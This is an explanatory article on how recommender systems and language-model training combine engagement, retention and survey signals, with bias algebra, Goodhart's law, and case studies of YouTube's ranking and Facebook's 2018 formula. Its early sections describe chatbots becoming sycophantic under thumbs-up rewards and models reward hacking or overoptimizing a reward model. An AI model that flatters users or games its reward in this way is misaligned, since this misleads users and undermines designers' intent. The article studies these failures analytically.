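# Combining Engagement, Retention and Survey Signals in Recommender Systems and Language Model Training

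## The signals, their errors, and when a weighted sum cancels them

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, songs or products to show a person, and in what order, as in a social media feed or video app. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learned to write by predicting text and that its developers then trained further to give answers people want. The companies behind both kinds of product want to serve what people value, but they can't observe value directly. They rely instead on signals, which are recorded behavior or answers that they treat as evidence of value, such as clicks, heart reactions and survey answers. Signals that companies infer value from, such as clicks, watch time and return visits, are called implicit feedback. A survey answer or a thumbs-up is explicit feedback, because the user states a judgment on purpose. Companies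 also get evidence from people other than users by paying annotators to rate items or answers.

Each signal has errors, and a system that maximizes the signal tends to exploit them. A feed that maximizes clicks fills up with clickbait. A chatbot that maximizes thumbs-up can become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Designers usually respond by combining several signals, hoping that one will make up for the faults of another. Whether this works depends mostly on whether the signals err in different directions, and less on how many there are.

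### Engagement, retention and surveys

Much of what outsiders know about these signals comes from a daylong workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) wrote it up in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

Engagement is an action by a user on one item, such as a click, like, comment, share or time spent watching. Platforms have far more engagement data than any other kind. It typically errs by rewarding provocation and bait. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) points out that people reply to posts that anger them, click to find out what a vague headline means, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. Many workshop participants had found that items with high predicted engagement scored worse on their platform's measures of quality. This relation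 is hard to establish from the items people saw, because a feed that ranks on both engagement and quality mostly shows items that are strong on at least one of them. The relation among those items can therefore differ from the relation among all items.

Retention is whether and how often a user comes back to the product. Platforms measure it per user, for instance by counting how many people are active on a given day. It is slow and noisy, and it can reflect habit. It also can't be traced to a particular item. When someone returns on Tuesday, the platform can't tell which of Monday's two hundred posts brought them back. Jonathan Stray still made a decent case for retention in the Tech Policy Press interview *ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, arguing that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. Retention also overlaps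 with engagement. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the product and came back less often.

In an item-level survey, a random sample of users answers a question about one specific item, such as whether a post was worth their time. Random sampling helps because a small share of users produces most clicks and comments. But the answers are sparse and sensitive to wording. Workshop participants got different results from "Does this post make you angry?" than from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adds social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of.

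Because so few people answer surveys, platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in those answers.

### How a feed turns predictions into one score

A feed orders items by score, highest first. A trained model first predicts how likely a given user is to take each possible action on each candidate item. The ranking formula then combines those predictions into a single score for each item. The core of the formula is typically a weighted sum, which multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, its weight, and adds the products. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked TikTok documents that describe a sum of four terms: the probability of a like, of a comment and of a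 play, and the expected playing time.

The weights can change which post ranks higher. For example, if a click counts 1 and a comment counts 20, a post with a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. A post with a 20% chance of a click and a 0.2% chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, so it ranks lower even though it would get twice the clicks. Facebook's 2018 formula gave comments a large weight in roughly this way. Employees mostly choose the weights by hand, using user surveys, their own judgment and A/B tests, which randomly assign users to versions of a product and compare the outcomes.

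Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how platforms should find the weights that maximize retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and ordinary usage data mixes the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

A claim that a platform "maximizes" something can therefore mean several things. The workshop report separates four levels of objective:

| Level | What it governs | Typical measures |
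|---|---|---|
| Topline | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdback | A team's goals over 6 to 12 months, judged against users who did not get its changes | Change in daily active users, impressions, quality |
| Launch | Whether one change ships, usually after 1 to 2 weeks of testing | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
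| Ranking formula | The order of items in each feed | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

The comparison group at the holdback level is a holdout, a set of users whom the company keeps on an older version for months or years to measure long-run effects. Results at these levels can conflict. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, and the largest effect came from switching off the terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertising. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. A two-week launch test would probably have favored the formula with fewer quality terms.

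A signal can also serve as a constraint, meaning it must stay above a set level while the system or its engineers maximize another. Stray and colleagues describe numeric guardrails of this type, which limit how far any later product change may lower a chosen measure.

### How a language model trains on reward scores

A chatbot writes its answers instead of sorting a stock of finished items, so training has to change the model that writes them. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the three usual stages. First, developers train a pretrained model on demonstrations written by people and keep a frozen copy as a reference. Next, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer the annotator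 preferred. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also fit the reward model to user reactions instead of annotators' comparisons, so that its score predicts, say, a thumbs-up.

The last stage does not maximize the score alone. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximizes the average of

reward(x, y) − β × log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

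where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the frozen reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a price: the model has to pay for making likely what the reference considered unlikely. An answer that training makes ten times as likely costs about 2.3β.

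The best solution to this problem multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add to one. Errors in the reward pass through the same exponential. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 0.5 compared with an equally good answer that started out just as likely. The overrated answer ends up about 1.6 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 150 times as likely at β = 0.1. A weak penalty (a small β) therefore allows substantial reward hacking, which means raising the reward through behavior that the designers did not want.

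### A linear model of the errors

Developers who train on several signals can add up reward model scores just as a feed adds up predicted actions, so the same algebra applies to both. Each signal can be written as the value v of an item, plus one or more biases, plus random noise. Each bias is multiplied by a loading, which measures how strongly it enters that signal. Milli and colleagues use a similar model in their study of ranking weights, but add a term for the effort that content producers put into manipulating each behavior.

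Here is an invented example, in which b stands for provocation and the noise terms are independent of one another:

- clicks = v + b + noise, with noise variance 1
- comments = v + b + noise, with noise variance 1
- survey = v − 0.5b + noise, with noise variance 4

Provocative posts get more clicks and comments than they deserve, and somewhat worse survey answers than they deserve. The survey is also much noisier.

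Averaging clicks and comments gives v + b, plus noise with a variance of 0.5. This halves the noise variance but leaves the provocation term, b, unchanged. Averaging in a thousand more signals with the same loading would remove almost all the noise but would not reduce b. An error like b is a shared error. It pushes several signals in the same direction, so adding them does not remove it.

A score that gives clicks a weight of one third and the survey two thirds has a loading on b of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0, so the bias cancels. But its noise variance is 1/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 4, or about 1.89, nearly four times that of the click-and-comment average. The bias-free score therefore has the lower average squared error only if provocation varies enough between posts, with a variance of b above about 1.39. If that variance is 1, the best mix of the click-and-comment average with the survey gives the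 survey a weight of only about 0.3, which removes a little under half of b.

Cancellation worked here because the loadings had opposite signs. If the survey had instead loaded on provocation at +0.5, it would have been less biased than clicks, but removing b with those two signals would require counting the survey twice and subtracting clicks once, giving a noise variance of 17.

The survey may have its own bias. If respondents overrate posts that flatter them, and this flattery bias f has a loading of 1 in the survey and 0 in the other signals, then the mix of one third clicks and two thirds survey removes all of b but includes two thirds of f.

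In general, k signals with fixed weights can cancel at most k − 1 independent biases. If the signals are scaled so that v has a coefficient of 1 in each, the weights must add up to 1 to keep that coefficient in the sum. For each bias to cancel, its weighted loadings must add up to 0. With m independent biases, this gives m + 1 equations in k unknown weights, which in general have a solution only if m is at most k − 1.

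Often they cancel fewer. Clicks and comments have identical loadings in the example, so they count as one signal for this purpose, and no choice of weights on all three signals removes both b and f. A bias that has the same loading in every signal also remains under any weights that add up to 1. This may well happen in practice. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* observes that "sensitive" content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan speech, often raises engagement and retention, and that platforms that asked users about it directly were often disappointed by how positive the answers were. This may not be an error if v means what the individual user wants, but if v includes harm to other people, it looks like an error common to engagement, retention and survey signals, and reweighting them will do little to reduce it.

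The result also requires knowing the loadings, which is difficult when v is unobservable. Designers can estimate them, for example by starting from a single signal whose meaning they are willing to assume. Platforms often predict survey answers partly from engagement data, so a predicted answer may carry some of the provocation bias that the real answer lacked.

Noise affects the best weights even when the loadings are known. Milli and colleagues proved that, when producers do not react, the weight on a behavior that is best for the user is proportional to the behavior's value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. Value-faithfulness means how much more often people take the action on the better of two items. A faithful signal that is hard to predict can therefore need less weight than a less faithful one that is easier to predict. When they applied this to about 70 million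 web addresses shared on Facebook, weights that accounted for variance produced more user value than weights that ignored it. Those weights also reduced misinformation, although they were not designed to.

### Why optimization unsettles the loadings

Weights that cancel a bias in last month's data will keep cancelling it only if the loadings stay the same, and there are good reasons to expect them to change.

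The general problem is called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, explain it through selection. Keeping only the top-scoring items keeps both good items and items whose scores are too high. The stricter the selection, the less the score differences among the remaining items need to reflect differences in quality.

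Random noise is a milder error than provocation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes a score that equals true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of score then splits between value and noise in proportion to their variances. For the average of clicks and comments, if value (v) and provocation (b) both have variance 1, each extra point is 0.4 value, 0.4 provocation and 0.2 noise. The noise pushes different choices in different directions and mostly averages out over a whole feed, but provocation pushes every choice the same way, so the feed as a whole becomes more provocative. Value still keeps rising in this simple setting, and would fall only if something else went wrong.

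The fitted relation usually fails because it stops holding outside the data it was fitted on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the data on which developers fitted a reward model. The reward model then scores length highly, and training produces answers longer than any in those data, until extra length stops helping. In the invented example, the survey's loading of −0.5 came from ordinary posts. A feed optimized for high scores will favor posts that provoke and still please the respondents, perhaps outrage aimed at the other side. If the loading for such posts is +0.5, the weights that used to cancel b now leave two thirds of it in the sum.

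Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in language models, which means optimizing a stand-in measure so hard that it keeps rising while the thing it stands for gets worse. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized answers against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. They attribute most of the fall to answers outside the reward model's training data, since independent noise alone could not have produced it. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the effect.

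A high correlation between measure and goal in ordinary data does not guarantee that strict selection on the measure is safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when errors have heavy tails, so that extreme values are not very rare, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation is 0.99. A feed selects far more strictly than that. They also simulated a recommender whose user was prone to addiction, in what they call a toy model. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, measure and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm scored about 56,500 on the goal, while the one with the highest measure scored 986. Averaging several measures reduces independent errors, but the error of the average still has a tail as heavy as the worst measure's. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the theory to errors that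 depend on the goal, and leave how best to aggregate several measures to future work.

Producers also change the content of a feed in response to the weights. In the model of Milli and colleagues, producers put effort into triggering each behavior in proportion to its weight and in inverse proportion to the difficulty of manipulating it. The model has two competing producers who exert equal effort, so the effects cancel and users lose nothing. This assumes that both find manipulation equally difficult, which seems optimistic for a platform where careful newsrooms compete with spam farms.

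A penalty for drift is the standard defense in language models. The reasoning above suggests that it should help, because loadings are most trustworthy near the data they came from. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that if the stand-in reward correlates with the true reward under the starting model's behavior, optimizing the stand-in minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. Their theory favors a different measure of drift from the usual KL divergence, and that measure did better in their experiments. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead optimize for the worst reward consistent with a given correlation. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. At any given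 distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Their result is compatible with the guarantee in *Correlated Proxies*, because a limit on how far the model moves can prevent the worst outcomes without making any particular distance safer.

Developers can also re-estimate the loadings during training by collecting fresh labels on the newly trained model's answers and refitting the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting a training run into k such rounds raises the final gold score by an amount that grows with the logarithm of k, but doesn't change the loss from random noise. Refitting also wouldn't remove a bias in the labels themselves, because people who like flattery will favor it in the fresh labels too. Their experiment could not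 capture this kind of bias because the gold model was right by definition.

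## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to predicted survey answers

YouTube has added signals to its recommender for more than a decade, mostly to make up for faults in the signals it already used. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and discovery there in 2011, recounted this history in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a post on YouTube's blog. Papers by Google engineers describe how the company combined the signals.

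### From clicks to watch time

The early recommender treated a click as evidence that someone wanted to watch a video. But people click before they watch, so a click mostly measures how appealing the title and thumbnail (the preview picture) are. Goodrow describes a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video that appears to show the match, finds somebody in a bedroom talking about it, and clicks on another video with the same result. If the first video had shown the match, the fan would have clicked only once, so maximizing clicks favors misleading videos.

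In 2012 YouTube added watch time, meaning how long people watch each video. The tennis fan leaves the bedroom commentary after a few seconds but watches the highlights for 20 minutes, and watch time captures that difference. Views fell 20% immediately, but YouTube kept the change. Cunningham and colleagues say that retention rose in the long term, but the public evidence for this is weak because the Goodrow post they cite gives no figure for retention.

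Watch time corrected for misleading titles and thumbnails, but it counted every minute equally. Goodrow mentions spending late nights on random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. Clicks can't correct either problem, because a video that someone watches compulsively gets both clicks and watch time.

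Watch time also became a company-wide goal. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post summarizing John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, recounts that in 2012 YouTube's leaders set a target of one billion hours a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time, and reached it in October 2016. That same year, according to the Los Angeles Times, YouTube changed its recommender to "focus on satisfaction," which it measured through surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The company was therefore ranking videos partly on satisfaction while its headline target was still hours. By April 2019 it had introduced an internal metric called "quality watch time" but had not decided how to calculate it.

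### Valued watchtime

YouTube introduced "valued watchtime" because people regret some of the hours they spend watching. Surveys ask viewers to give a video they watched one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts. A model predicts the ratings that viewers didn't give, and YouTube tests it on survey answers kept out of its training data. Goodrow doesn't say how accurate the predictions are.

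The predictions are probably more accurate for some videos than for others. Platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had found that the same survey model worked better on some kinds of content than on others, and gave cats and politics as an example. Answers also bunch at four and five stars, so a cutoff at four stars removes the clear failures but can't separate a decent video from an excellent one. A 2018 YouTube survey tried to spread the answers out by offering one negative option and four positive ones: "not good," "good," "very good," "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding."

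Valued watchtime multiplies the minutes watched by one if the viewer approved of the video and by zero otherwise, so a video the viewer disliked adds nothing, however long it is. In a weighted sum of minutes and stars, by contrast, a long enough video could make up for a terrible rating. Valued watchtime is still biased toward long videos, because among videos that viewers approve of, an hour-long one counts six times as much as a ten-minute one.

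The recommender also uses shares, likes and dislikes, and Goodrow says their importance varies from person to person. If someone shares everything they watch, including videos they would give one star, the recommender gives their shares little weight. In the linear model from the previous section, this amounts to estimating the loadings separately for each user.

### Quality ratings that overrule satisfaction

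Goodrow explains why YouTube does not rely on satisfaction alone with the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. A viewer who believes the claim may click on the video, watch to the end, give it five stars and share it. If value includes accuracy, or the interests of people other than the viewer, all of these signals overstate the video's value, and no set of positive weights on them will correct the error.

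YouTube therefore brought in judgments from people other than the viewer. Evaluators around the world rate videos and channels using published guidelines, and medical doctors and other experts help with specialist subjects. For news and information, the evaluators consider the expertise the topic requires, the reputation of the speaker and channel, and whether the video delivers what it promises. They also look for inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or harmful content. YouTube trains classifiers to reproduce these ratings and applies the classifiers to every video. It gives more promotion to news and information videos that score well for authority, and demotes any video classified as "borderline," meaning close to breaking YouTube's rules.

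Goodrow writes that these judgments can overrule clicks, watch time, surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The evaluators also make mistakes, and he concedes that there is often no clear consensus about misinformation. But their mistakes have little to do with how much people who believe a video enjoy it, so these mistakes are unlikely to add to the errors in the other signals.

YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. Scientific American reported that Google said at the time the change would affect fewer than 1% of videos. In the United States, watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels that viewers did not subscribe to fell by 70%. This figure depends on YouTube's own classification, so it presumably excludes harmful videos that the classifier missed.

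Goodrow also argues that borderline content was never especially popular. Flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round, and according to surveys, borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. These findings are less reassuring than they seem, because a personalized recommender can find those viewers and keep showing them borderline content.

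### The tabloid demotion

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and started to demote them. Both published accounts of the effect on watch time come from Goodrow, and both say it eventually rose. His 2021 post says that watch time rose by 0.5% over 2.5 months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Doerr's earlier book quotes him as saying that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered by three months and risen above that of a holdout group.

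Both accounts can be true of the same experiment if the post leaves out the early dip. Watch time would have fallen in the first weeks, then risen above its old level by about the eleventh week. It is unclear from the post whether 0.5% is the average over the whole period or the level at the end. If it is the average, the later gain must have been larger than 0.5% to make up for the dip. Both accounts contain the same number with opposite signs, which is a little suspicious, and one of them may misreport it. In both, watch time was higher after roughly three months.

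A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have given the opposite result, as with Facebook's experiment on quality terms. Neither account of the YouTube result explains the recovery, but people who saw fewer trashy videos may have come back more often. If so, tabloid content affects watch time measured over three weeks differently from watch time measured over three months, and measuring for longer can partly substitute for adding another signal.

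### The 2019 multitask ranker

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that ranks suggestions for people who are already watching a video. An earlier stage picks a few hundred candidates. For each one, the ranker predicts the user's engagement, such as clicks and degree of involvement with the video, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings.

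A single neural network makes all the predictions, which lets rare signals like ratings benefit from patterns learned on plentiful ones like clicks. But if every task uses exactly the same internal features, conflicting tasks can get in one another's way. The ranker therefore contains several smaller networks, called experts, that process the same input and can pick up different aspects of it. Each objective has a gate, a small component that decides how much to use each expert. For objective k and input x, the mixture is

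g_k1(x) × e_1(x) + g_k2(x) × e_2(x) + … + g_kn(x) × e_n(x),

where e_1 to e_n are the outputs of the experts and the g terms are the gate's weights. Clicks and likes can then share one expert while relying on others to different degrees.

The ranker also corrects for position bias. People may click on a video and watch it because it was at the top of the list, even if they would have liked another one more. A model trained on this behavior learns to favor whatever the old system ranked highly. Position bias is another error that these signals share, since a high position brings more clicks, more viewing and probably more likes.

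In this case, though, the engineers can observe the cause of the error, because the system records where it placed each video. They added a small side network, the "shallow tower," which takes the video's position and related information and whose output is added to the main prediction during training. The side network can then account for the clicks that come from position, leaving the main network to learn what comes from the video. This method depends on the record of positions, and the system has no comparable record of how misleading a thumbnail was.

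All this gives better predictions, but engineers set the weights for the final score by hand, including how much a like counts relative to a click.

### Survey answers as part of the reward

Google researchers also built satisfaction into the stage that picks candidate videos. They started from a recommender that YouTube had trained by reinforcement learning, which has a system try actions and makes the ones that lead to high reward more likely. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that recommender only nominated videos for a separate ranking model, and its engineers judged it by watch time.

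*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed what the nominator was rewarded for. The researchers first used more than two million interactions with survey answers to check whether surveys contained information that behavior did not. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but people who had finished the same share often gave very different ratings.

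Only about 2% of users respond to the surveys, and thousands of engagement signals arrive for every answer. The researchers added a second output to the network to predict whether a user would be satisfied with an item, defined as a rating of four or five stars. Most answers were positive, perhaps because people are more willing to answer about things they loved, so a model could end up predicting that every user is satisfied with every item. To prevent this, they gave negative answers three to five times the weight in training and corrected the predicted probabilities for the imbalance. They also blocked the survey predictor from altering the features it shared with the nominator, and they used the engagement reward alone until the predictor had learned enough to be useful.

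The reward is engagement multiplied by the predicted probability of satisfaction. Plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The version that worked set the reward to zero when the probability was below 0.75 and multiplied as before above that level.

Suppose engagement is measured in minutes watched. Under plain multiplication, a 60-minute video with a 50% chance of satisfying the user gets a reward of 60 × 0.5 = 30, while a 10-minute video with a 90% chance gets 9. With the 0.75 threshold, the first video gets 0 and the second still gets 9. But a 60-minute video with an 80% chance would get 48, so the threshold does not remove the advantage of length. It also makes the reward jump at 0.75, so a small prediction error near that point can decide whether a video gets nothing or most of its engagement reward.

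In live tests lasting over a month, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both measures rely on predicted survey answers, but from a different model than the one in the reward. Real survey answers also improved, with 0.48% more five-star ratings and 1.89% fewer one- and two-star ratings. Likes rose by 0.53%, while dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%. These reactions are more reassuring because the researchers had not used them to train the satisfaction predictor. If the gains had come only from exploiting errors in predicted survey answers, dismissals probably would not have fallen.

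### The Learned Ranking Function

YouTube's multitask ranker still needed a formula to combine its predictions into one score. YouTube designed this formula by hand and tuned its weights by Bayesian optimization, an automated search that uses past trials to decide which weights to try next. Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou had similar arrangements. Each new signal adds at least one more weight to search over, which makes it hard to add signals or change goals. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaced YouTube's formula with a small trained model.

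The Learned Ranking Function uses predictions of short-term behavior to estimate longer-term outcomes. Its reward is a vector with one number for each objective. The first number measures the primary objective, the user's satisfaction with what they watch. Wu and colleagues take this measure from the 2021 version of the paper by Christakopoulou and colleagues, so the experiments in that paper were probably also run on YouTube. The other numbers measure secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues do not identify. For each objective, the system adds up the rewards over a user's later activity, counting distant rewards less than near ones. The formal goal is to maximize the total for the primary objective while keeping the total for each secondary objective above a minimum.

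Someone who leaves the YouTube homepage may come back through search an hour later. Earlier work on ranking whole pages typically assumed that rewards end when the user leaves the page. YouTube's system instead estimates the value of leaving, which is the future reward expected if the user clicks on nothing. It learns this from pages that users left without clicking. The lift of a video is the future reward after a click on it, minus the value of leaving. A video that the user would have replaced with something equally good later has a lift of zero, however long they would watch it.

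To turn lift into a ranking, Wu and colleagues assume that a user looks through the list from the top. At each video the user clicks, leaves the page, or moves on to the next one. When a page has only one objective, they prove that the best order ranks videos by

score = [ p_click / (p_click + p_leave) ] × lift,

where p_click is the probability that the user clicks on the video when looking at it, and p_leave is the probability that they leave the page at that point.

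The formula follows from comparing two neighboring videos, A and B. Write s for the chance that browsing stops at a video, so that s = p_click + p_leave. Putting A first gives an expected lift of

p_A × L_A + (1 − s_A) × p_B × L_B,

because the user reaches B only if browsing doesn't stop at A. Here p_A is the click probability for A and L_A is its lift. Putting B first gives the same expression with the letters exchanged. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when p_A × L_A / s_A is greater than p_B × L_B / s_B, and these are the two scores.

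For example, suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of the user leaving, and a lift of 4. Video B has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of the user leaving, and a lift of 3. A scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and B scores about 0.83 × 3 = 2.5, so B goes first even though A has twice the chance of a click and a higher lift. Few users leave at B, so most who skip it will go on to see A. The expected lift is 0.526 with B first and 0.520 with A first.

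In this model, the value of leaving depends on the user but not on what the page showed them. If a page full of lurid thumbnails drives someone away for a week, the formula therefore includes the clicks lost on that page but not the damage to later visits.

The first version YouTube launched was simpler and multiplied the predicted click rate by the lift. In an A/B test, it beat the old formula by 0.21% on the satisfaction metric (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Replacing the click rate with the full fraction, which accounts for users leaving, added another 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%). Better modeling of how people read a page therefore gained about three times as much as the initial switch to a learned function. These tests lasted only weeks, and the tabloid demotion shows that a change's effect over a few weeks can have the opposite sign from its effect over three months.

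The model has only about 10,000 parameters, so YouTube can train many versions side by side. Each version is trained on a small share of traffic, such as 1%, so that it learns from the results of its own recommendations.

### Weights that adjust to keep a constraint

With several objectives, the system predicts a separate lift for each and adds them up:

score = [ p_click / (p_click + p_leave) ] × (lift_1 + w_2 × lift_2 + … + w_m × lift_m).

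At any moment this is still a weighted sum of lifts. At first the weights were fixed, and Wu and colleagues often had to search for new ones after adding a feature or changing the model's design. Later they had the system recompute the weights during training.

To get fairer data for this, the system occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list. It records the rewards that follow if the user clicks, and zeros otherwise. For each secondary objective, it then calculates how strongly the actual reward correlates with the combined lift under a trial set of weights. Each correlation must reach a minimum chosen by the engineers. Among the weights that meet these minimums, the system looks for those that disturb the primary objective least, measured by the average squared size of the terms they add to the score.

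With one secondary objective, the weight is zero if the ranking already satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, the system solves a quadratic equation to find the weight that brings the correlation exactly up to the minimum. With more than one secondary objective, Wu and colleagues found that handling the constraints one after another worked well.

In one example from the paper, a change to the model's design that was not meant to alter the balance between objectives moved a secondary objective by 13.15% under fixed weights. With the constraints in place, the same change moved it by 1.46%.

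The likely reason is that weights apply to predictions, and a new model makes different predictions. Suppose the primary lift has a standard deviation of 1 across videos, the secondary lift has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are independent. With a weight of 1 on each, the secondary objective accounts for 20% of the variance in their sum. If a new model doubles the spread of the secondary predictions, that share rises to 50% with the same weights. If each new secondary prediction is exactly twice the old one, halving the secondary weight restores the old ranking, and a binding correlation constraint produces that same halved weight.

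This problem applies to any fixed weighted sum of predictions, including the bias-cancelling mixture in the previous section. Retraining the click model or the survey model can change the loadings of the predicted signals, even if users and video makers behave as before. So weights tuned in an A/B test are reliable only for the models that were running during the test.

Fixed weights can still be right if the platform knows the relative value of each signal. If a like really is worth two minutes of viewing, a better model of likes should be allowed to change the ranking and the resulting outcomes. A constraint could hold back that improvement, because it adjusts the weights to keep an outcome near its target. But platforms rarely know the true relative values. They mostly choose weights because they like the results of a test, and a constraint seems better for maintaining those results.

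It doesn't show that the results are good, though. Wu and colleagues set the minimum levels through live experiments, so the system preserves whatever balance the engineers preferred, along with any error that all the objectives share. The formal goal also set minimums for long-term totals, while the system enforces a narrower constraint, a correlation with the immediate reward from showing a video.

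### Predicting which behaviors go together

By September 2026, YouTube used a large model to predict clicks, saves, dismissals and other behaviors, and a smaller policy trained by reinforcement learning to turn the predictions into recommendations. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found room to improve the information the large model passed to the policy. The large model gave a separate probability for each behavior, which doesn't show how often behaviors occur together. In the paper's illustration, a user has a 20% chance of clicking and a 10% chance of saving, and the chance of both is 5%, whereas it would be 2% if the two were independent. The relationship can also differ between kinds of video, since people may click on some videos to watch once and save others to watch again.

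They added outputs that predict such combinations directly, along with outputs for behaviors that the model had previously predicted only for users who clicked. Giving the existing predictions more weight in training brought no improvement. That would raise the weight of every save, for instance, while the new outputs focus training on cases where a save and a share occur together.

In the panel of suggestions beside a video, the added outputs raised valued watch time across YouTube by 0.08% and cut low-quality impressions by 0.42%. These gains came from better training of the existing predictions, before the policy received any of the new ones. On the homepage, where the team passed 11 new predictions to the policy, low-quality impressions fell by a further 0.64% and engagement rose slightly. Better predictions improved both measures, whereas changing weights that are already well chosen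 can usually improve one only by worsening the other.

The notification results are the most striking because they also include retention. YouTube sent 7.21% fewer notifications, daily active users rose by 0.17%, and 1.05% fewer people opted out.

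## Facebook: the 2018 formula for meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, in its best-known ranking change, Facebook began ordering its News Feed, the main scroll of posts, to increase "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a combination of signals. Several of the heavily weighted signals rise when a post is provocative. The change was close to the opposite of YouTube's usual approach of adding signals that could correct its existing ones.

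Most of the public evidence comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Researchers at Harvard, including a team at the Shorenstein Center, turned them into a searchable collection called FBArchive.

### What Facebook wanted

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the company's data scientists never worked out why. They suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem, and some staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

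In public, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason, citing research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Both reasons favored a formula that rewarded interaction between people over viewing.

### How the formula scored a post

Facebook gave itself little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how it did so. The company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also analyzed experiments that had given some posts a few more likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. This produced the following scale for the first half of 2018:

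| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report the same points for everything except event replies.

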